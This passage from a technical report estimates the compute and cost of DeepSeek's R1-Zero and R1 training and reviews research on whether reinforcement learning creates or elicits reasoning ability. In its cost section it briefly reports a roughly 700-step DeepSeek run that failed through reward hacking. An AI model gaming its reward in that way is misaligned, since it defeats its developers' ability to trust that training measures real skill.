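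The main unknown is now the average length of an answer. DeepSeek plots the length during training but doesn't give an overall average. Epoch AI based its estimate of 4,000 tokens on the January version of the paper, with answers reaching about 8,000 tokens towards the end of training. The revised paper covers a longer run. The length limit was higher in the last 2,200 steps, and answers suddenly became longer, but those steps make up only about a fifth of the total. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens before the change and 12,000 after it, the average for the run would be about 5,700 (own calculation).

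Measured lengths of finished answers are similar. In R1's fine-tuning data, the mathematics samples average 6,094 tokens and the code samples 7,436. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, measured an average of 11,000 tokens for R1-Zero and 6,000 for R1. The R1-Zero figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it describes the fully trained model and answers were much shorter early in training. A range of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore seems wide enough.

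Epoch AI's allowance of 8 FLOP was for answers of 4,000 tokens, and longer ones need more for attention. If the attention part grows in proportion to length, the figure at 10,000 tokens is about 10 FLOP (own calculation). The two ends of the range are then:

5.32 million rollouts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

5.32 million rollouts × 10,000 tokens × 37 billion × 10 ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

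This is between 0.2% and 0.6% of V3's pretraining compute, and between one thirtieth and one hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate.

One of Epoch AI's simplifications makes these totals a little low. Its 8 FLOP include only one forward pass, which writes the answer. DeepSeek's software runs at least two more over the finished text, one through the reference copy to calculate the penalty for drift and one through the current model to start backpropagation. At 2 FLOP each, these two passes raise the range to between 9.5 × 10²¹ and 2.8 × 10²² FLOP (own calculation). The revised paper confirms Epoch AI's assumption that the model trains on each answer only once, so repeated passes over old answers add no compute.

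### Adding the stages that produced R1

R1-Zero's training used the most compute, but R1 also had two reinforcement-learning stages of its own. DeepSeek gives the number of steps only for the second, 1,700, so we estimate R1's compute from GPU-hours instead. R1 took 41% as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, and its batches were the same size as R1-Zero's in at least the first stage, so 41% of R1-Zero's FLOP is a reasonable guess.

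The compute used for fine-tuning is easier to calculate. The 804,745 samples contain 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them for two to three passes at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Generating the reasoning samples, which make up about 4.1 billion of those tokens, took 4 FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek does not report how many wrong answers it discarded, so the upper figure in the table assumes one rejected answer for every answer kept. All the figures are this report's calculations.

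| Stage | Low estimate, FLOP | High estimate, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²² |
| R1's two reinforcement-learning stages | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 8.0 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tuning on the 804,745 samples | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
| Writing the reasoning samples | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² |
| Share of V3's pretraining FLOP | 0.3% | 1.0% |

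The two middle rows may overlap, because DeepSeek's 41,000 hours for R1 probably include the fine-tuning. Adding the extra forward passes gives a range of 0.5% to 1.3%. The estimate exceeds 1% only with both the longest answers and the strictest count, so the total was probably below 1%.

### Checking the count against the hardware

R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours provide an independent check, because they allow at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the H800's 16-bit peak rate. The table compares three possible counts with this maximum (own calculation).

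| Count | FLOP | Share of the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 6.1 × 10²³ | 170% |
| 10,400 steps of 8,192 answers | 1.0 × 10²³ to 3.2 × 10²³ | 28% to 88% |
| 10,400 steps of 512 answers | 6.3 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²² | 2% to 5% |

R1-Zero's training could not have reached Epoch AI's compute figure with 16-bit arithmetic, even if it had used all 147,000 GPU-hours. With 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would have had to run at 85% of their maximum speed for eight days to reach it, compared with 17% in V3's pretraining.

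The middle row treats all 8,192 answers written in one round as a single step, a possible misreading of DeepSeek's paper. Under that reading, reinforcement learning would have had to reach 28% of the hardware's 16-bit peak. V3's pretraining reached only about 35% under far more favorable conditions, and the way DeepSeek organised the reinforcement learning makes it very unlikely that it was nearly as efficient.

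R1-Zero's utilisation of 2% to 5% is in line with what Epoch AI's researchers now assume. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into money for models from two other Chinese companies. For reinforcement learning, they assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning in both places. The disagreement between text and appendix is a sign of how little anyone has published about utilisation in reinforcement learning. The R1-Zero estimate falls well within the appendix's range but overlaps the main text's range only at 5%.

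In January 2025, Epoch AI considered this possibility and rejected it. It calculated that reinforcement learning would use as many GPU-hours as pretraining only if utilisation were five times lower than in pretraining, or around 5% of the 8-bit peak, and it called such low utilisation unrealistic. R1-Zero's utilisation was only about 1% to 3% of that peak (own calculation). The reinforcement learning still took few GPU-hours because it required so little arithmetic.

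Epoch AI's January estimate overstated the FLOP by a factor of 30 to 97 and the arithmetic done per GPU-hour by a factor of 6 to 20. These errors mostly cancelled out in the cost, because the first raised the estimated number of GPU-hours and the second lowered it. Epoch AI put the cost of R1-Zero's training at $1 million, about five times the disclosed $202,000 (own calculation).

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the figure. It repeated the 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the 2 trillion tokens and the 20% share in a later newsletter issue about how far reasoning models can scale. It noted that the estimate had "many uncertainties", but used it as a baseline for guessing at o1's training. The original article still had no correction in November 2025, two months after DeepSeek's disclosure.

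An estimate based on GPU-hours would also have been wrong. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the compute figures in its model database, recommends counting operations where possible, because hardware estimates depend on an assumed utilisation. It gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. Applying that range to R1-Zero's GPU-hours gives 1.1 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 5 to 29 times the new count (own calculation). For comparison, the widest error band in the database, used for entries marked "speculative", is a factor of 31.

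### Why the GPU-hours bought so little arithmetic

Each chip processed about 1,540 tokens per second in pretraining, but an average of between 59 and 146 (own calculation) during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was slower mostly because the model had to generate its own training text.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the software can feed thousands of tokens through the model at once and keep the chips busy. When a model writes an answer, it must finish each token before starting the next. For every new token, the chips fetch the parameters they need from memory, and if only a few answers are in progress, each fetch serves only a few multiplications. R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time on 512 chips, which is 16 per chip at the start of a round and fewer as answers finish. The problem is somewhat smaller for V3 than for most models because its form of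 attention does a lot of arithmetic on long texts.

Waiting for the longest answers probably wasted even more time. Updates began only after a full round of answers was finished, and the answers in a round varied widely in length. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took 650 rounds over 198 hours, an average of 18 minutes per round, including updates (own calculation). Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second per request. At that speed, an answer of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, one of 10,000 takes just over three minutes, and one that reaches the 32,768-token limit takes 11 minutes. After the limit doubled, an answer could take 22 minutes.

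If at least one answer in every round reached the length limit, generating the answers would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours (own calculation). This is a rough upper estimate, because early rounds may have had no such answers and DeepSeek could have generated text faster in training than it did for customers. But a single attempt that never reaches an answer, out of 8,192 at hard problems, is enough to make a round last that long. For much of each round, most of the chips' capacity was probably idle.

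Guo and colleagues report using a small add-on to V3 that predicts several tokens ahead; the main model then checks these predictions together. They say this greatly shortened the wait for the longest samples. They also kept extra copies of the most heavily used experts so that these would not hold up the rest.

The updates were efficient. The software sorted answers by length and packed them into fixed-size blocks to avoid processing empty space, and reused the scheduling method from V3's pretraining. At pretraining speed, R1-Zero's updates would have taken 4% to 10% of its GPU-hours (own calculation), with the rest going to writing and scoring answers, waiting, and moving data.

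Some of that was spent loading and unloading the model. The chips' memory could not comfortably hold every copy DeepSeek needed, so it divided the work into modules and moved the model out to ordinary system memory or disk after each one. One module loaded the current model and wrote the answers. Another loaded the reference copy and ran the answers through it. A third loaded the current model again, in the form needed for training. At three loads per round, 650 rounds required nearly 2,000 loads of a model with 671 billion parameters (own calculation).

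Checking the answers was also slow, because the software had to compile programs and run them against tests. DeepSeek did these checks while the chips ran other modules, which avoided most of the delay.

The 5,000 hours spent on fine-tuning data give some idea of how much chip time the reinforcement-learning loop itself added. Counting only the reasoning answers that DeepSeek kept, each chip produced about 225 tokens per second (own calculation), well above R1-Zero's 59 to 146. The model wrote answers for the fine-tuning data without stopping for updates, so the chips didn't have to wait for the last answer of a round.

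The GPU-hour share and the FLOP share are therefore both correct, but they have different uses. The GPU-hour share, 5.5%, is the one to use for estimating what R1 cost or how long a cluster was busy, while the FLOP share, below 1%, is the one for placing R1 on a curve of ability against training FLOP.

### What the $294,000 leaves out

Much of the press mistook DeepSeek's total for the cost of building the model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* reported that the model took $294,000 and 512 chips. A wire report on CTV News said that R1 trained for a total of 80 hours on those chips, but that figure covers only the R1 column of DeepSeek's table. At $2 per chip-hour, 80 hours on 512 chips comes to about $82,000, and most of the remaining money went to R1-Zero's 198 hours.

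Other outlets were more careful. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that the figure excluded the much larger cost of V3, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put at about $6 million. DeepSeek's own figure for V3, which Willison quoted when the model came out, was $5.576 million at the same rental rate. The work on R1 accounts for 5% of the combined cost of about $5.9 million (own calculation). Anyone starting without a base model as good as V3 would have to pay for both.

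The $5.9 million covers only the training runs that led directly to R1. DeepSeek first experimented on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but gives no hours for this work. The cost table also leaves out two other runs that DeepSeek reports, one applying the R1-Zero method to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and one of about 700 steps that went wrong through reward hacking. It omits the six smaller models released alongside R1 as well, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other companies' models on R1's 800,000 samples. By the usual rule, training all six took between 7 × 10²¹ and 1 × 10²² FLOP, at least as much as the low estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (own calculation).

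The table also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, since it prices each hour as if DeepSeek had rented the hardware. Critics had raised the same objection to the V3 figure in January. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by Fortune (2025), called $6 million for R1 wildly misleading because it left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had stated that exclusion in its own report, so the people who repeated the number without mentioning the exclusion were mainly at fault.

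The cost of the missing research can only be guessed. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If the final training runs for V3 and R1 made up a similar share of what DeepSeek spent on compute to develop them, the total would be between $26 million and $61 million (own calculation). DeepSeek has published nothing that would confirm or rule out such a figure.

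## Why a small amount of reinforcement learning had a large effect

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than a hundredth of the compute of V3's pretraining and provided a far smaller share of the information the model learned from. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general argument in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction, while in reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, it generates thousands of tokens and then receives only a signal of whether its answer was correct.

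### One bit per answer

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both outcomes are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which Ord uses as the ceiling for pretraining. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Once training is well under way, the model can predict most of this information from context, leaving about 3 bits to learn.

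A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit, and less if the model usually succeeds or usually fails. For a success rate *p*, the information is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per answer when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.34 bits at 6.25%. Ord assumes 10,000 tokens is a reasonable length for a reasoning model's answer, so the reward gives at most 0.0001 bits per token.

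The table applies this reasoning to DeepSeek's two runs, assuming 3 bits per token for pretraining and the full 1 bit for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts (own calculation).

| | V3's pretraining | R1-Zero's reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | 44 trillion bits | at most 5.3 million bits |
| The same in bytes | 5.6 terabytes | 0.67 megabytes |
| Bits per 10¹⁵ FLOP | about 13,000 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

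Per FLOP, pretraining supplied between 16,000 and 51,000 times as much information as reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's format reward adds a little information to the right-hand column early in the run and none once every answer uses the tags. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights take up a million times as much space as all the information the rewards could have supplied.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He adds that partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while much of pretraining goes to learning details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that reinforcement learning gives a model depth in the tasks it trains on and pretraining gives it breadth.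 R1's scores fit that guess, with large gains in mathematics and contest programming and small ones in factual recall. But the guess doesn't explain where the depth came from, since under a megabyte of rewards seems far too little to teach competition mathematics.

A small amount of reinforcement learning could be enough if the model only had to choose among things it could already do. Twenty bits of information are enough to pick one item out of a million. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change could still improve a model's reasoning. They froze Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only a few extra numbers, which a fixed random pattern spreads through the network. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 76% to 91%.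 Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to 83%.

One explanation for the difference between training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning is that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store all of them. In reinforcement learning, the reward shows which features matter, and the rest average out over many attempts.

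The 15-point gain probably overstates the effect. In a second set of runs, the same model started at 88.2% on the same test, so some of the improvement may have come from the prompt or the answer format. Harder tests give better evidence. After training on competition problems, training just 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes and produced about two-thirds of the full gain (own calculation). A new method of doing mathematics could not fit in 26 bytes, so the training must have redirected abilities the model already had. R1-Zero's gain was much larger and involved all of its parameters, so it may have worked differently.

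### What V3-Base had already read

DeepSeek's own explanation starts with the pretraining data. Guo and colleagues state that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text. The data included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of people reasoning through problems. Guo and colleagues argue that training on this data let the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then found and strengthened the good ones.

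DeepSeek has addressed the suspicion that it copied OpenAI. Some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI during the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining.

Outsiders cannot check that denial, because DeepSeek has not released the training data. But V3-Base's data end in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, and OpenAI never published o1's raw chains of thought. So any OpenAI text in the data would have come mostly from ordinary chat models, whose answers are much shorter and rarely include self-corrections.

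As a control, DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's version. So a model can gain from reinforcement learning without having been trained on the output of a reasoning model. The experiment cannot show whether it would gain without having been trained on human reasoning, since the training data for a mathematics base model contains a lot of it.

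### Giving the base model more attempts

If the ability was already in the base model, the base model should sometimes get hard problems right by itself. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Researchers draw a larger number of answers, *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. Pass@k can be much higher than single-attempt accuracy. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92% (own calculation).

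*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

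The trained models did better on every benchmark when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The same pattern appeared on programming and visual problems and with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, all of which left single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

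Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, because guesswork almost never passes a full set of tests. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers and found that it would readily have produced them, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

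These results are strong evidence about fairly short training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would produce different results, and they did not test V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters.

They also used "ability" in a sense few users would share. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Most of what R1's users gained was the ability to get correct answers reliably, whichever side is right about where the model's ability came from.

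R1-Zero's training depended heavily on what the base model could already do. Over the whole run, the model made an average of 26 to 60 attempts at each training question, depending on which of DeepSeek's two figures for the number of questions is right (own calculation). It learned nothing from a question if all of those attempts failed. However, learning from easier questions could help it solve harder ones later in the run, and pass@k measured on the original base model does not capture that.

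### Training with random rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's score even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They traced the effect to the clipping term in GRPO, which can favour whatever the model already does often. Here, the model often reasoned by writing program code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to more than 90%. The same method often failed on Llama 3 and on OLMo 2, an open model family.

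Others attribute the large effect to leaked test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the base model's starting score was probably too low because the test prompt did not suit the model. Part of the gain would then come from the model adapting to the prompt.

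The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. R1, however, beat DeepSeek-V3 by 53 points on that exam, so neither leaked questions nor a change of format can account for much of its improvement. The experiments with random rewards are mainly a reason for caution about results from Qwen, the model family used in a large share of the published work on this question, including much of the work by Yue and colleagues.

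In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards as a measuring tool on checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked, but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards produced large gains only in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more selective set of texts.

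One of their experiments separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it was trained on. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When trained on answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When trained on answers written by the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Those 5 billion tokens added only 0.13% to the model's training text (own calculation), yet they greatly changed how it responded to the same answers and rewards.

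Mao and colleagues emphasize their best runs more than the averages. One of these runs rose from 13.5% to 80% accuracy. Such figures need care because picking the best of 16 random runs by accuracy brings back some of the information that the random rewards were meant to exclude. The averages don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs after the same training with correct rewards. This result is useful for understanding R1 because it shows that a base model's score before reinforcement learning can be a poor predictor of its score afterwards.

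### The case that training adds ability

ProRL, a method from Nvidia, is the best-known attempt to show that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if training goes on long enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how Nvidia took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Long runs tend to stall because the model settles on a few kinds of answer and stops producing others. Nvidia countered this with looser clipping, a weak penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and occasional resets of that copy.

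ProRL's training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, roughly four times as many per active parameter as R1-Zero's (own calculation). Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. ProRL concludes that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions, as Yue and colleagues observed, only in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere.

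Single-attempt scores can't settle that, so in *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of them at Nvidia, gave ProRL models and their base model up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model didn't, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved another 2,388. On a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL scored 96% with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048. On a few other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

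The losses are less certain than they look. On the 2024 AIME, the base model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL version reached 83.3%. AIME answers have only 1,000 possible values, so a program that guessed at random 8,192 times would almost certainly hit the right one (own calculation). A model with more varied wrong answers will score higher on such a test without reasoning any better. Puzzles with small whole-number answers have the same weakness. The 48 gains are harder to attribute to lucky guesses, because training usually makes a model's answers less varied. Thirty-nine of them were outside mathematics, which fits the view of ProRL's developers about where there was room to improve.

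All these experiments are limited because nobody knows exactly what the base models were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models from scratch. They pretrained networks of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

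On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The gains reached 42%.

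A second experiment varied how often a particular kind of story, such as one about a school rather than a zoo, appeared in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to these stories when they made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing successes more frequent. The gain was modest, though. The models learned to chain more of the operations they already knew, and whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The networks were also much smaller than V3-Base, and the arithmetic stories were much simpler than olympiad problems.

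### Results from 2026

Several groups have since looked for new abilities in agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first, each model had 64 attempts per question. The trained model solved 5 questions that the base model never solved, and failed 1 that the base model did solve. After supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions, the model solved 3 that the base model never solved and failed 7 that it did.

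Zhai and colleagues overstate the gain from reinforcement learning when they call it substantial. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least as good as 5 gains to 1 loss would occur about one time in nine (own calculation). Questions with two independent searches also gave 5 to 1, and combining the two sets lowers that probability to about one in fifty. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained 3 and lost 3. The effect is probably real, but it is small. Zhai and colleagues also found that it came from shifting weight among the base model's existing strategies, towards those that made better use of search results.

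*KARL* (2026) describes a larger search agent built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen, and the developers took this as evidence of new ability. Sixteen attempts are too few to support that conclusion. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average will fail sixteen times in a row 85% of the time (own calculation), so the base model might have solved many of the remaining problems with more attempts.

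By late 2026, the more careful researchers had stopped looking for a single answer to whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or elicits existing ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes them to whatever lets the model reach new behaviour, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the question can't be answered without specifying what the base model can do. Qu proposes measuring, before training starts, how often the model produces a complete correct solution and how well it carries out each separate step when someone else puts the steps together.

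If a model knows the steps of a task and often combines them, reinforcement learning makes its existing successes more frequent. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it to combine them. If it lacks the steps, it needs other training first. Qu tested this on synthetic tasks with three small models. Some checkpoints carried out every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

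Qu's account fits the evidence better than either of the original positions. It explains why Yue and colleagues found no new ability in mathematics, which base models are trained on extensively, and why Zhang and colleagues found some on problems just beyond their models' training. It also largely explains how so little information could have such a large effect. A few million bits are ample for making useful behaviors more frequent, and probably for teaching a model to combine steps it already knows, but not for teaching the steps themselves.

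V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME before any reinforcement learning, so most of R1-Zero's gain belongs in the first of Qu's groups. Some of the gain on the hardest problems may belong in the second. A large-*k* comparison of V3-Base with R1-Zero would show how much, and the experiments on smaller models can't replace it.

### The same training on a weaker base

Guo and colleagues produced DeepSeek's most direct evidence on the role of the base model by training Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, in two ways. They gave one copy of the base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions. They fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 samples from R1's training, a form of distillation. The table adds R1-Zero for comparison. All scores are single-attempt percentages.

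| Test | Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning | Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 50.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored about as well on AIME as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own early reasoning model, which scored 50.0%. With distillation, the Qwen model scored 26 points higher than it did with reinforcement learning.

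The gap between the first and last columns is the best evidence of the base model's effect. R1-Zero finished 31 points ahead of the Qwen 32B run on AIME (own calculation), after a similar number of training steps. The two models also use similar amounts of compute per token, with 32 billion active parameters in Qwen 32B and 37 billion in V3. If the batches and answers were of similar size too, both runs took roughly the same reinforcement-learning compute.

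Distillation also took little compute. By the usual rule, two to three passes over R1's samples took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model, less than a third of the low estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (own calculation). The information argument suggests that distillation worked so well because the model learns something from every token of a sample, while reinforcement learning gives it one bit for a whole answer. Even at a tenth of Ord's 3 bits per token, the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's samples carry 1.3 billion bits, about 240 times as many as all of R1-Zero's rewards (own calculation). In tests by Yue and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning.

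Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, but going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's early failures support the first half of that conclusion. It began with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning alone brought large gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek attributes this to the larger models' capacity, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B improved under the same kind of training despite being as small as the 7-billion-parameter model that failed. Alibaba had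 already trained Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics.

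## Why estimates from pretraining compute miss the gain

In early 2025, an analyst could have used a rule of thumb to predict R1's score from V3's score and the size of R1's extra training. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 scored 59.1% after about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. The table shows the gain this rule predicts for R1, using three measures of the extra training (own calculation).

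| Measure of R1's extra training | Addition to V3's pretraining | Predicted gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP, at the high end of the range | 1% | 0.05 |
| GPU-hours | 5.5% | 0.3 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of January 2025 | 20% | 1.0 |

R1 actually gained 12.4 points. A more accurate compute count would not have corrected the prediction, since even Epoch AI's figure, about 20 times the high estimate in the first row, gives a gain of only one point. A better curve would not have helped much either. The calculation starts from V3's real score, so only the curve's slope matters. A 12.4-point gain from 1% more compute would require a slope of about 2,900 points per tenfold increase in compute, on a test with a maximum score of 100 (own calculation).

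### Why the two kinds of compute don't add up

Adding pretraining compute to reinforcement-learning compute is a mistake because it assumes that a FLOP of either produces the same improvement.

The logarithm makes the consequences worse, because after 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, another 1% of pretraining adds almost no benefit. V3-Base had had no reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's reinforcement-learning compute grew about 10,400-fold, or four tenfold increases, between the first training step and the last. On a logarithmic scale of total training compute, the same run covers less than three thousandths of one tenfold increase (own calculation). OpenAI's charts for o1 avoid this problem by plotting reinforcement learning on its own axis.

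An analyst could correct the total by counting each FLOP of reinforcement learning as, say, a thousand FLOP of pretraining only if the exchange rate between them were stable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found no stable rate in a setting where they could control both stages. They pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of the solution right.

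For models of four sizes, they compared different splits of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, putting nearly everything into pretraining worked best, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

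How much a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model depends on how much pretraining and reinforcement learning the model has already had. An extra FLOP helps equally in either stage only when compute is split optimally between them. If language models behave at all like the chess models, R1, with under 1% of its compute in post-training, was probably far from that split, at a point where extra reinforcement learning would have helped more than the same amount of extra pretraining. This comparison is very uncertain, because the largest chess model had a billion parameters and its reinforcement learning used the same kind of puzzle it was tested on.

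### Compute-equivalent gain

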